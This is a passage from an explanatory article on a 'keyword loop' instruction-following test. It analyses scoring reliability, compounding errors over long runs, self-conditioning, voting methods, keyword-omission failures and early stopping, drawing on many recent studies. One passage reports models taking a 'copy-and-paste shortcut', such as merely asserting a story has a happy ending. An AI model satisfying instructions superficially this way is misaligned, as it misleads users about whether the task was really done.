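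The same pattern appears in instruction following. For *CAPITU* (2026), a Portuguese-language benchmark, a person judged 100 cases without seeing the program's verdicts. All 53 of the program's passes were right, but 8 of its 47 failures were wrong. Five of those eight came from a check that required more bullet points than the model had produced, although the responses were correctly formatted as lists. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) reports a similar bug, in which a program mistook a line of formatting for a title. After a correction, 18 of the 19 audited checks agreed with human labels every time, on samples of 15 to 31 responses.

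If the same holds for the keyword loop, a score from a strict program is more likely to be too low than too high. But a substring check can also pass runs that should fail. With only 100 cases, a person could read every failed run and a sample of the passes in an afternoon, which would settle most doubts about a score like 58.

### When a model is the judge

No version of the six checks tests whether the sentences make sense. "River the of window river" satisfies the inclusion rule for "river" as well as a real sentence does. The checks also don't show whether a model produced the record round by round or invented it afterward, because both kinds of record can be equally consistent.

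A second language model can judge whether the sentences make sense. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses program code to check requirements with a definite test, such as the presence of a keyword, and asks a model only about matters such as tone or topic. On a benchmark of 820 labelled cases, this did significantly better than asking a model to judge the whole response. The same division suits the keyword loop, where the model could also help split an untidy run into sentences and keywords before the program checks it.

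Using a model for the keyword checks themselves is riskier. Chen and Wan asked several open models whether their own sentences contained the required keywords, and compared the replies with a program's verdicts. They scored the agreement by F1, which combines the share of a judge's "yes" verdicts that are right with the share of true successes it finds. LLaMA2-7B-Chat scored 90.1, but a judge that always said "yes" would score 90.2 if the model's sentences passed at the same rate as in the main test, about 82%. Falcon-7B-Instruct scored 71.2, compared with 71.3 for always saying "yes". Vicuna-7B scored 4.7, so it recognised almost none of its own successes.

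These were small models from 2023, and a current one would find a word in a sentence far more reliably. But even a small error rate adds up over a long run. A 25-round run involves fifty verdicts, two per round. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 1% of them, independently each time, it would fail about 40% of flawless runs. A program that compares the words makes no random errors of this kind and takes almost no compute.

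## Why do long runs fail when each round is easy?

A model that gets almost every round right can still fail most long runs, because a run passes only if all of its rounds are correct. Suppose that the model obeys both rules in any given round with probability p, and that an error in one round does not change the odds in the others. Two rounds in a row then succeed with probability p × p, and a run of n rounds with probability p to the power n. The horizon length is the number of rounds at which this probability falls to one half. Setting it equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives a formula:

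```
chance of an error-free run of n rounds = p^n
horizon length                          = ln(0.5) / ln(p)
```

The horizon length is 69 rounds at a round accuracy of 99% and 693 rounds at 99.9%. At such high accuracy, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in single-step accuracy can greatly extend the length of task a model can finish. They note that the formula simplifies by assuming that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects an error, and much of their paper tests the first assumption.

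### What the original scores imply

Zheng and colleagues ran 20 cases at each of five lengths, so the formula predicts a score equal to the average of p^5, p^10, p^15, p^20 and p^25. If one error fails a run, GPT-3.5-Turbo's 58% corresponds to a p of about 0.962.

| Rounds | Chance of an error-free run | Expected passes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82% | 16.5 |
| 10 | 68% | 13.6 |
| 15 | 56% | 11.2 |
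| 20 | 46% | 9.2 |
| 25 | 38% | 7.6 |

These are estimates, not published results. They imply that GPT-3.5-Turbo obeyed both rules in 96% of rounds and had a horizon length of about 18 rounds. If it broke the two rules equally often and independently, it followed each one about 98% of the time. The 95% interval for its score, 48 to 67%, corresponds to a horizon length of roughly 13 to 25 rounds.

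Text-Davinci-003's 98% corresponds to a per-round accuracy p of about 0.9987 and a horizon of just over 500 rounds. Its 40-point lead could therefore come from a difference of less than four points in p.

GPT-4 made no errors in 1,500 rounds. A model with a per-round accuracy of 0.998 would do the same about 5% of the time, so the perfect score only rules out accuracies below about 0.998, at 95% confidence. GPT-4's horizon could have been as short as 350 rounds. No run was longer than 25 rounds, so the figures for both stronger models are extrapolations.

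### Three ways to score 58%

A constant error rate is only one explanation for GPT-3.5-Turbo's score. The error rate could also rise as a run goes on, or the model could misread the prompt in 42% of cases and fail those at any length. All three patterns produce about 58 passes:

| Rounds | Passes if the error rate is always 3.8% | Passes if it rises from 0.4% to 11% | Passes if the model misreads 42% of prompts |
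|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.5 | 18.7 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 13.6 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| 15 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| 20 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 11.6 |
| 25 | 7.6 | 4.5 | 11.6 |

In the rising pattern, the error rate climbs in equal steps from round 1 to round 25. A model with this pattern would pass nearly all of its 5-round runs but fewer than a quarter of its 25-round runs. But with 20 runs per length, the number of passes at each length typically varies by about two by chance, so even results broken down by length might not show whether the error rate is rising or constant.

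Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, warns that the share of runs with no errors falls as runs get longer, whether or not the error rate rises. Serval therefore reports the hazard, the chance that a run makes a given kind of error at a given step if it has not made one before. A tester could measure this for the keyword loop by recording the round in which each run first went wrong.

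### Does accuracy stay constant on other tasks?

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a running total. The model first receives a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number between -99 and 99. In each turn it receives one of these words, looks up its number, adds it to the total and reports the new total. In one example in the prompt, "apple" is worth 5 and "banana" 0, so the total after both is 5. "Cherry" (7) and "grape" (-4) then bring it to 8. The prompt contains the whole list and each turn supplies the next word, so the model doesn't have to plan or know any facts.

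Sinha and colleagues ran this on two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If accuracy were constant across turns, p would be about 0.955 or lower, close to the estimate for GPT-3.5-Turbo on the keyword loop.

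However, Sinha and colleagues also found that turn accuracy fell as the turns went on. Turn accuracy is how often a model correctly updates the total it last reported, even if that total was already wrong, so errors carried over from earlier turns can't fully explain the decline.

The models were nearly perfect at looking up a number or adding two numbers when they had no running total to keep. But when they were given the numbers directly and only had to keep the total, their accuracy slowly declined. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the decline comes mainly from keeping track of a changing value. The keyword loop also has a changing value, but the model only has to copy it, which is presumably easier than adding to it.

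A similar decline appears when a model executes a whole procedure in one response. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) reports that average accuracy across 15 models fell from 63% on 5-step arithmetic procedures to 20% on 95-step ones.

### Separating old mistakes from long text

Two things could explain why turn accuracy falls. A longer text may be harder for a model to use, whatever it contains, or the model's earlier mistakes may make new ones more likely, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. In an ordinary run, the text and the number of mistakes grow together, so their effects are hard to separate.

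Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of text length from the effect of earlier errors. They replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier answers were correct, any drop in accuracy since turn 1 had to come from the length of the text. If accuracy fell further as they planted more errors, the errors caused the additional drop.

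Both effects appeared. Larger models handled long text better. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, each with well over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

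Self-conditioning could well occur in the keyword loop. A model that has printed "long winter" as its keyword might be more likely to choose a phrase again. Nobody has tested this, but the same method would work. A tester could plant phrases as keywords in the first ten rounds of a run and see whether the model breaks the selection rule more often in round 11 than after ten correct rounds.

However, if one error fails a run, self-conditioning can't explain GPT-3.5-Turbo's 42 failures, because it begins only after the first error. It would lower round accuracy but not run accuracy. Explaining the original scores therefore requires knowing whether accuracy falls while the history is still correct.

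Serval's experiment provides some evidence from Qwen3-8B, which processed a ledger of 400 records one at a time with thinking turned off. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a short code in capitals, add two numbers and copy a random string. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The error rate for the code and the sum, which depend only on the current record, stayed between about 0.4 and 0.5% per step. The error rate for duplicates, which depend on much earlier records, rose from 0.19% in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterward.

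The second figure still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, although that left only five late errors on each of two machines. So accuracy can apparently fall without self-conditioning, at least when a step depends on distant text. A round of the keyword loop depends mostly on the line just above it, so it is more like copying the code than spotting a duplicate. Roughly constant accuracy is therefore plausible, but Serval's data don't rule out a modest rise in the error rate even for the easy steps.

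### Thinking, shorter histories and self-checking

A thinking model writes out its reasoning before it answers. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models no longer showed self-conditioning, and their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training that rewards correct answers may weaken the models' tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the text. The software also deletes the reasoning after each turn, so the model works out the next answer afresh. Prompting Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

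Thinking also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These are the longest lists for which a model still gave the right total at least 80% of the time. If accuracy per addition is constant, the horizon length at 50% would be about three times as long, or some 6,800 additions for GPT-5. These results are for 2025 models, which newer ones have replaced.

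A more recent test is closer to the keyword loop because it involves copying. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open thinking model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard 128-bit fingerprint of a text, through 196 calls to small programs. The programs did the arithmetic, and the model had to copy four large numbers from one call to the next without changing a digit. On one provider, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those (62%) were correct. The formula converts this to an accuracy of about 99.75% per call and a horizon length of about 280 calls.

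That estimate is probably too high, because another 71 runs on that provider never produced a fingerprint. Some were development runs that Pai and Xian stopped early. Counting all 71 as failures would lower the success rate to 20% and the horizon to about 84 calls.

Sinha and colleagues also tried showing the model only its most recent turns. Gemma3-12B lasted longer as they shortened this window, because the window contained fewer of its old mistakes. This works for a running total because the next total depends only on the last one and the new word.

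Asking models to check their own work was less successful. Sinha and colleagues told them to verify the previous total before each new addition, and to recalculate it from the start if necessary. In the early turns, this helped Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step. But the checks were so long that the models ran out of context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved because they often failed at the check itself, sometimes by making new arithmetic errors.

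*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason to doubt self-checking. Across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks, putting failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10 to 20%. Performance dropped even when a model had correctly identified the attempt as wrong or had received outside feedback. This fits poorly with the finding that thinking removes self-conditioning. The results may differ because Sinha and colleagues planted only wrong totals, while a failed attempt at a reasoning problem gives the model a whole line of argument to imitate.

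Checking should be easier in the keyword loop than in either study, because the model only has to find one word in the sentence above. But a model that checks a sentence after printing it has to be able to replace the sentence if it is wrong, and the prompt doesn't say whether a corrected round counts.

### Why one bad round need not spoil the next

If a model adds 46 instead of 64 in the third turn of a running total, every later total is 18 too low unless another mistake cancels it. In the keyword loop, however, an invalid keyword doesn't make the later rounds wrong.

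Suppose both tasks have 25 steps, with 96.2% accuracy per step and no self-conditioning. On average, about 63% of the running totals will be right, because each one requires all the additions before it to be right. In the keyword loop, 96% of the rounds will be right. Both tasks still have only a 38% chance of an error-free run. Much of the compounding in the keyword loop therefore comes from the scoring rule, and only the count of rounds behaves like a running total.

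The prefix score would also give this model 63% on the keyword loop, because it treats the loop like a running total. Low run accuracy can also hide that a model made one mistake and then continued correctly.

### Would a short history be enough?

To write the next round, a model needs only the instructions, the last keyword and the number of rounds completed. A program could therefore send it just these three things each round and leave out the earlier sentences. Models would probably do at least as well this way as with the full text, and weaker models would probably do better, because they would have no old keywords to confuse with the current one. No one has published results on this for the keyword loop.

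Serval's results suggest that the program should supply the count. In the ledger task, the model's count was correct in all 8,000 steps when nothing interrupted it. But when Serval secretly raised one written count by ten, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. An exact reminder of the true count before every message returned the model to the correct count within two steps. The model seems to have relied on the last number it had written, so a short history containing a wrong number would preserve the mistake.

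Deleting text can also hurt performance. Pai and Xian found that gpt-oss-120b's success collapsed when the software stripped its reasoning from earlier turns. Even moving the same words from the reasoning channel to the visible reply made it fail, usually within the first 24 calls. Sinha and colleagues removed the Qwen3 models' reasoning between turns without this problem, so the right amount to delete probably depends on the model and how it was trained.

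In the keyword loop, a model run at a temperature of 0 and given only "river" and a round number may write almost the same sentence each time "river" comes up, and pick the same next word. If that word leads back to "river", the run will repeat the same cycle. The prompt allows this, so the run would pass, but the pass would mean little.

### Is a 50% chance of the right token enough?

Zheng and colleagues write that when a model executes a program, the whole output will be correct as long as the model gives each correct next token a probability above 50%. This seems to contradict the compounding formula.

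At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most likely token, so it gets every token right if each correct token has more than half of the probability given the correct tokens before it. With ordinary random sampling, a model that gave each correct token 51% would almost never get through even a hundred tokens.

The compounding formula therefore needs a different reading for the original experiment. GPT-3.5-Turbo ran at temperature 0, so whether it followed the rules in each round depended on the exact text it was given, not on chance. The p of 0.962 is best understood as an estimate of the share of such texts that the model handled correctly, rather than its chance of success on any particular one. Long runs remain a problem even with the claim about 50%, because the condition has to hold at every token and each extra round adds more tokens where it might fail.

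Zheng and colleagues make the claim only for mechanical execution, which they contrast with open-ended writing. The keyword loop mixes the two, and free choice complicates the claim in both directions. After the second sentence of the "art" run, a model might give "sculpture" 30%, "painting" 25% and "photography" 20%. None reaches 50%, but all are valid, so choosing the most probable one would be correct.

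A model can also pick an invalid word when valid words have most of the probability. Suppose ten valid words have 6% each and one invalid word has 40%. The valid words total 60%, but a model at temperature 0 will pick the invalid one. The condition for the keyword loop should therefore be that the single most probable token is valid.

It is also often unclear whether a token is correct when the model writes it. If the keyword is "wood" and the sentence begins with "The", the model can still fit the keyword in later, and it breaks the inclusion rule only if the sentence ends without it. Beginning each sentence with the keyword, as Text-Davinci-003 did, satisfies the rule immediately.

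Most tokens in a run don't affect whether it passes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, 2025) argues that the same is true of long outputs generally, because only about 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. It also argues that reliability need not fall exponentially if the number of these tokens grows more slowly than the text. That condition doesn't hold in the keyword loop. Every round requires the model to use the current keyword and choose a valid new one, so the number of points where the run can fail grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

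### Splitting the task into single steps

A program can ask the model for one step at a time, rather than a whole run at once, and correct errors as they occur. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that did this and solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, without an error. The puzzle had 20 disks and took 1,048,575 moves. In each call, the program gave gpt-4.1-mini the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. It discarded overlong or badly formatted answers and kept asking until one answer had come up three more times than any other.

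In the simplest case, with one right answer and one wrong one, a vote that requires a lead of k selects the right answer with this probability:

```
1 / (1 + ((1 - p) / p)^k)
```

With a p of 0.962 and a lead of three votes, the error rate per step would fall from 3.8% to about 0.006%, and a 25-step run would succeed 99.8% of the time. But p must be above 0.5, for much the same reason as in Zheng and colleagues' claim. Voting selects the model's most common answer, so it helps only if that answer is right.

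Voting can't be applied directly to the keyword loop, because ten correct answers might be ten different sentences. Instead, a program could check each round against the two rules and rerun any round that fails. The rerun would need a higher temperature or a different prompt, since at temperature 0 the model would probably repeat its mistake.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) shows that splitting and voting can fail on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue pieces on a single row have to swap sides. With 13 pieces of each color, this takes 195 moves. Asking for each move in a separate call generally worked better than asking for the full solution. But with 12 pieces of each color, OpenAI's thinking model o4-mini solved only 16% of the puzzles, even with voting.

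At most positions o4-mini almost never went wrong, but at a few it was wrong more than half the time. It typically lost a piece while copying a long row of identical ones. Voting can't fix this, because most of the votes are for the same wrong answer, and a model given only the latest position can't detect that a piece is missing. Different models had largely different hard steps, so the difficulty depended on the model as well as the puzzle.

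Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, gives the model a little more context when its answers disagree. The program first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the move if all the answers agree. If they don't, it requests sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the one before. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then takes a vote on the disputed move. This raised o4-mini's success rate from 16% to 56% with 12 pieces of each color, and it solved 76% of the puzzles with 13. With 13, it used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone.

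In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step in a larger puzzle right half the time when it started from that position, and every time when it started two moves earlier and worked forward. A correct recent history can evidently help a model, much as an incorrect one can hurt it. This is a reason to test the keyword loop with the last two or three rounds in view, as well as with only the last keyword.

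The keyword loop may have fewer hard steps than Checkers Jumping, since a single word is easier to copy than a row of 27 cells and the model chooses every keyword except the starting word, which comes from the prompt. If eight of the 20 starting words led GPT-3.5-Turbo into a hard round within the first five, it would probably fail at all five lengths with those words, because runs from the same word may begin with the same sentences. That would account for 40 of its 42 failures. The results would then be nearly the same at every length even though the model had understood the prompt, and a horizon length of 18 rounds would not describe any of its runs.

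## How do models break the keyword rule?

A round can go wrong in the sentence, where the model breaks the inclusion rule, or in the new keyword, where it breaks the selection rule. Zheng and colleagues published no breakdown of errors, so it is unknown which mistakes caused GPT-3.5-Turbo's 42 failed runs. These invented examples show the possibilities:

| Error | Current keyword | Sentence | New keyword |
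|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword left out | bus | "Nobody came to the party." | party |
| Keyword inflected | bus | "The buses stopped at noon." | noon |
| Synonym used | bus | "The coach stopped at noon." | noon |
| Compound split | snowstorm | "Snow fell before the storm." | storm |
| Old keyword used | snow (previously bus) | "The bus was late again." | late |
| New keyword is a phrase | bus | "The bus stopped in deep snow." | deep snow |
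| New keyword not in the sentence | bus | "The bus stopped in deep snow." | winter |

The last two errors break the selection rule and the rest break the inclusion rule, though a lenient checker would accept "buses".

Using an old keyword is hard to tell apart from simply leaving out the current one. In the "art" run, every sentence after the first contains an old keyword as well as the current one, which the rules allow. If Text-Davinci-003 had left out the current keyword in one of those sentences, the sentence would probably still have contained an old one because the topic was so narrow.

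Models can confuse consecutive instructions. In an example from *The SIFo Benchmark* (2024), Llama3-70B-Instruct was told to remove the word "the" from a text, but it also deleted every "film", a word that only the next instruction mentioned. In the keyword loop, the next keyword doesn't exist yet, so a model could only confuse the current instruction with an earlier one.

### Why models miss required words

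Most studies of required words supply all the words in the prompt, so they test the inclusion rule but not the selection rule. Including a keyword is fairly easy when it is the only instruction. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o included the keyword 98% of the time, but wrote the required number of sentences only 73% of the time. Even at 98% per round, a model would have a 40% chance of missing at least one keyword in 25 rounds.

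In Chen and Wan's 2023 test, which asked for about four keywords per sentence, GPT-3.5 included 98.7% of them. At that rate, it would have passed about 82 of the 100 cases in the keyword loop. Missed keywords would then explain only 18 of the 42 failures, and the rest would have to come from the selection rule, the round count or the scoring. This is a rough estimate. Chen and Wan accepted inflected forms, which hides some errors, but one keyword should be easier to fit into a sentence than four.

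To find out why models miss keywords, Chen and Wan estimated how much each earlier token contributed to the next one in two small open models, LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. At almost every layer of both models, the model's own response tokens contributed more on average than the keywords or the rest of the instruction. Chen and Wan suggest that the models attend too little to the keywords.

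That measurement is weak evidence by itself, because any model has to use the last few words to continue a sentence grammatically. In a more convincing experiment, Chen and Wan increased the weight of the keywords in the models' attention calculations without retraining the models. The share of sentences containing every keyword rose from 82% to 89% for LLaMA2 and from 80% to 89% for Mistral.

The models' internal states also seemed to encode how many keywords had been used so far. Chen and Wan trained a linear predictor to estimate this number from a model's internal state at each token. Its predictions correlated with the true number at 0.85 to 0.90 across four models. However, the number rises as a sentence gets longer, so the predictor may partly have been detecting the position in the sentence.

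The attention problem should be different in the keyword loop. After the first round, the current keyword is in the model's own response, so a model that attends mostly to its own text can still pick it up. But that text also contains the old keywords, and attending to it more won't help the model choose the current one.

Chen and Wan also asked for stories in which a particular sentence, such as the second, had to contain a given word. GPT-3.5 put the word in the right sentence only 37% of the time, but within one sentence of it 68% of the time. GPT-4 scored 72% and 90%. The models mostly had trouble working out which sentence was which. The keyword loop largely avoids this problem by having the model number each round.

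### More words, longer words and a fixed order

Li and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-3.5 included every keyword in 98% of its texts when given three keywords, but in only 13% when given 15. Changing the temperature and other sampling settings made little difference.

A keyword's position in the prompt also affected whether models used it. Li and colleagues shuffled lists of 3 to 20 keywords and recorded which ones the models used. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-13B used words near the start of the list more often, while LLaMA2-7B used words near the end more often. The paper is inconsistent about LLaMA3-8B, which it lists among the models that use later words more often but describes as having coverage that falls from the first position to the last.

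A preference for early words could cause errors in the keyword loop, where only the latest keyword counts. The models Li and colleagues tested had to use every word on the list, so they never had to ignore an outdated one. GPT-4 showed the preference in that test but made no errors in the keyword loop.

Models were also more likely to omit compound words such as "jellyfish". With five keywords per sentence, GPT-4 included 58% of the compounds and 92% of the other words, while LLaMA-13B included 35% and 74%. Li and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the way models break words into tokens. In the keyword loop, a model can avoid this problem by choosing short, ordinary words.

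Li and colleagues reduced these failures by splitting the task. A program checks which keywords are missing, prompts the model for a new sentence containing only those, merges it with the earlier text, and repeats. With 15 keywords and up to four repetitions, the share of LLaMA2-7B's texts that missed at least one keyword fell from about 96% to 3%. Discarding failed texts and starting over helped much less. The keyword loop already splits the task, with one keyword per sentence, so we can't infer much about a run of 15 rounds from the steep decline between three and 15 keywords.

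*Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) tests whether models can use required words in a given order. Its benchmark, Ordered CommonGen, puts each of 192 four-word sets in all 24 possible orders and uses six prompt wordings, which makes 27,648 prompts for each of 36 models.

| Model | All four words included | All four in the right order |
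|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-405B | 99% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93% | 34% |

Llama3.1-405B scored highest for keyword order, but when asked to use "number", "wear", "shirt" and "run", it wrote about the number on the back of a shirt and left out "wear". Under one of the prompts, the small model Gemma2-2B wrote "The dog jumped off the dock into the water" for all 24 orders of "dock", "dog", "jump" and "water". It apparently produced the most natural sentence instead of following the requested order.

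The models also handled nouns better than verbs. On average, they included all four words in 91% of sentences when all were nouns and 37% when all were verbs. This fits the idea that choosing nouns made the "art" run easier, but fitting four verbs into a sentence is much harder than fitting in one, so a single verb might cause no trouble.

### Is opening with the keyword a shortcut?

Sakai and colleagues also gave the models an example that would work for any four words: "My favorite words are apple, place, tree, and pick." A model that copied the pattern could get a perfect score without writing a meaningful sentence. Llama3.1-405B's score rose from 74% to 88% with this example, but most models got worse at following the order. They often kept trying to write natural sentences.

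*UNSPECIFIC* (Sharma, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a related habit, which it calls the copy-and-paste shortcut. Many benchmarks get their instructions from a model that reads an existing article and lists its features. These instructions can be so specific that another model can satisfy them by pasting their wording into its own article. The paper also gives the example of a model that is asked for a story with a happy ending and just adds a sentence saying that it has one.

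To make the task harder, the researchers based the instructions on features that two similar articles shared, then tightened any instruction that a model had satisfied without seeing it. GPT-5 Mini's success rate on news articles fell from 90% to 78%. The researchers also shortened each article to a quarter of its length and checked whether the summary still met the instructions. In the finished benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 85% of the instructions in its full news articles but only 23% in the summaries.

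A summary can score low even if the model took no shortcut, because summarizing also removes details that belonged in the article. Sharma and colleagues tested this by having models write short articles directly. In one comparison on news, GPT-5 Mini satisfied 81% of the instructions in full articles, 39% in summaries and 42% in short articles, so length explains most of the gap between its full articles and summaries. For Llama-3 8B, the figures were 33%, 7% and 21%, so length explains less than half of the gap.

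Text-Davinci-003 opened every sentence with the keyword, which resembles this shortcut because it meets the requirement with very little effort. But the inclusion rule requires a particular word, so copying that word is the task. In the "art" run, the keywords are also the topics of the sentences. "Sculpture is a three-dimensional art form" would make no sense without "sculpture", and any summary of it would have to mention sculpture.

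A closer equivalent would be to write "My keyword is wood" in one round and reuse the pattern in the next. Zheng and colleagues' prompt allows both this and opening with the keyword, because it requires only that the sentence include the keyword, wherever it appears and however little it adds to the meaning.

A tester could measure how much a model benefits from putting the keyword first by requiring it to be the last word of the sentence instead. The model would then have to plan the sentence around the keyword. If its score fell sharply, its success on the original task probably depended on putting the keyword first. The results from Ordered CommonGen suggest that this version would be harder for many models.

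### Why the keywords can go round in circles

A model at temperature 0 that sees only the instructions and the last keyword can't avoid a cycle in a long enough run, because each keyword always leads to the same next one:

```
next keyword = f(current keyword)
```

Since the number of words is finite, some keyword must eventually come up a second time, and from then on the run repeats itself.

The keywords could start repeating quickly. The first sentence of the "art" run ends with "mediums", and the second, about mediums, ends with "art". A writer who always produced those two sentences and chose the last word as the next keyword would alternate between "art" and "mediums" forever. The fourth sentence ends with "sculpture", which had been the keyword one round earlier.

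Text-Davinci-003 skipped the last word only in rounds 2 and 4, the only rounds in which using that word would have repeated an earlier keyword. Two cases could easily be a coincidence, but this is what one would expect from a model that reads the earlier rounds and avoids repeating itself.

If the model is given the whole history, it is no longer guaranteed to fall into a cycle, because the text gets longer every round and the input never repeats. If "art" comes up again, the input now includes the earlier sentence about art, which may lead the model to write something else. With random sampling, keywords will still recur, but the same keyword can lead to different sentences.

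None of this prevents a cycle. A model that has already written "art, mediums, art, mediums" may well continue the pattern.

How soon a keyword repeats depends on how many words the model chooses among in practice. If each keyword led to a random word from a pool of N, a run would contain about √(πN/2) different keywords before one repeated, which is about 88 for a pool of 5,000 words and 12 for a pool of 100. A 25-round run that stayed within a narrow topic would therefore probably contain a repeat, even if the model had no tendency to cycle.

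### Evidence from repeated rewriting

No published study tracks the keywords over a long run of this task. The closest evidence comes from experiments modelled on the telephone game, in which a message changes as people pass it on.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts through chains of 50 steps. At each step, a model saw only the previous text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. They used 20 starting texts and six models, ran each combination five times, and measured the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

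They wanted to know whether texts that started out different would end up alike. For each property, they fitted a straight line to the values at the start and end of the chains:

```
final value         = I + s × starting value
attractor position  = I / (1 - s)
```

The attractor is the value that the texts approach as the process continues, provided that s is between -1 and 1. For example, if I is 0.4 and s is 0.2, the texts approach 0.5 from any starting value. The closer s is to zero, the less the starting text matters and the stronger the attractor.

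Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. Toxicity, for instance, quickly fell to nearly zero. Attractors were strongest when models had to continue the text and weakest when they had to rephrase it, so looser instructions caused more convergence. The keyword loop gives a model a lot of freedom, so runs from different starting words might drift toward the same subjects. But the experiment did not measure subjects, and its models could not see the earlier steps, whereas models in an ordinary keyword run can.

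Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models with 7 to 9 billion parameters translate English texts into other languages and back 100 times. One chain through Thai began with a text about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell on a passing car. By the tenth round, the text was about a bus being fined, and by the hundredth, it was about a small car receiving compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

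Temperature had a large effect on accuracy. In chains through French, Llama-3.1-8B lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and almost none afterward when the temperature was close to zero, but its accuracy kept falling at a temperature of 1. The stability near zero would be expected if the text soon reached a version that translates back into itself, a cycle of length one. More detailed instructions to preserve the meaning also reduced the losses.

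Unlike these translation chains, where any change of meaning is an error, the keyword loop lets the subject change or stay the same. A run that narrows to one topic or cycles between two words therefore breaks no stated rule.

### Measuring repetition

The simplest measures are the number of distinct keywords and the round in which the first repeat appears. A third, easily borrowed from Sakai and colleagues' benchmark, is the number of different sentences divided by the total. The table shows all three for the "art" run and for two invented five-round runs. One invented run alternates between the first two sentences of the "art" run, and the other only repeats "Art is long".

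| Measure | Original run | Alternating run | "Art is long" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distinct keywords, including the first | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Round of the first repeat | none | 2 | 1 |
| Different sentences | 100% | 40% | 20% |

These measures are comparable only between runs of the same length, because longer runs have more chances to repeat a word. They can also miss a narrowing of topic. The original run gets a perfect score on all of them, although every sentence is about art or sculpture. Four of its five sentences contain an earlier keyword, so counting such sentences would reveal the narrowing.

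A tester who wants varied keywords should put a rule against repeats in the prompt. That would also make the task harder, because the model would need to see all the earlier keywords, not only the last, and compare each new one with them.

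## Why do models stop early, skip rounds or lose count?

A run can obey both rules in every round it contains and still fail. The model may stop after 12 of 25 rounds, jump from round 12 to round 25, write "and so on" in place of the missing rounds, or continue past round 25. It may also repeat the same lines until it reaches the length limit. Any of these could have happened in GPT-3.5-Turbo's failed runs.

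Even a weak tendency to stop early would cause many failures, because the model has to continue 24 times to complete a 25-round run. If it had a 1% chance of stopping at each of those points, about a fifth of its 25-round runs would fall short, and it would fail about 13 of the 100 original cases. A rate of about 4% would account for all 42 of GPT-3.5-Turbo's failures, even if the model never missed a keyword.

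### Shortcuts and stop words

In their algorithm tests, Zheng and colleagues banned "...", "Repeat" and "Continue" to keep models from skipping steps as the output grew longer and more repetitive. In one prompt, they describe phrases like "Continue this process" as "lazy shortcuts" and warn that too little computation would produce a wrong answer.

The stop word "halt" in bracket matching dealt with a model that kept writing after it should have finished, rather than one that stopped early. GPT-3.5-Turbo still got a third of the answers wrong, so failing to stop was not its only problem.

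The keyword-loop prompt has neither safeguard. A tester could automatically stop every five-round run when the model writes "6.", but this would hide whether the model runs past five rounds, which the test should measure.

The exit condition also has to be correct. In one of the printed algorithm prompts, a column counter runs from 1 to 4. The prompt tells the model to stay in the same row if the counter is at most 4 and to move to the next row if it is greater than 5, which leaves no instruction for 5. In the printed run, the model moved to the next row anyway. It apparently followed the obvious intention instead of the exact words, which was helpful here but isn't quite what a test of literal execution is meant to measure. The keyword-loop prompt's instruction, "Iterate 5 times", has no such gap.

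### Documents of up to 500 sections

*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on stopping and skipping. Its benchmark, VOLTBench, consists of requests for documents with 5 to 500 sections, such as chapters of a novel, diary entries, floors of a building or Python functions. The prompts tell the model not to stop until it has completed every section, and to write a closing marker after the last one. He and colleagues ran each prompt five times to see how much the results varied.

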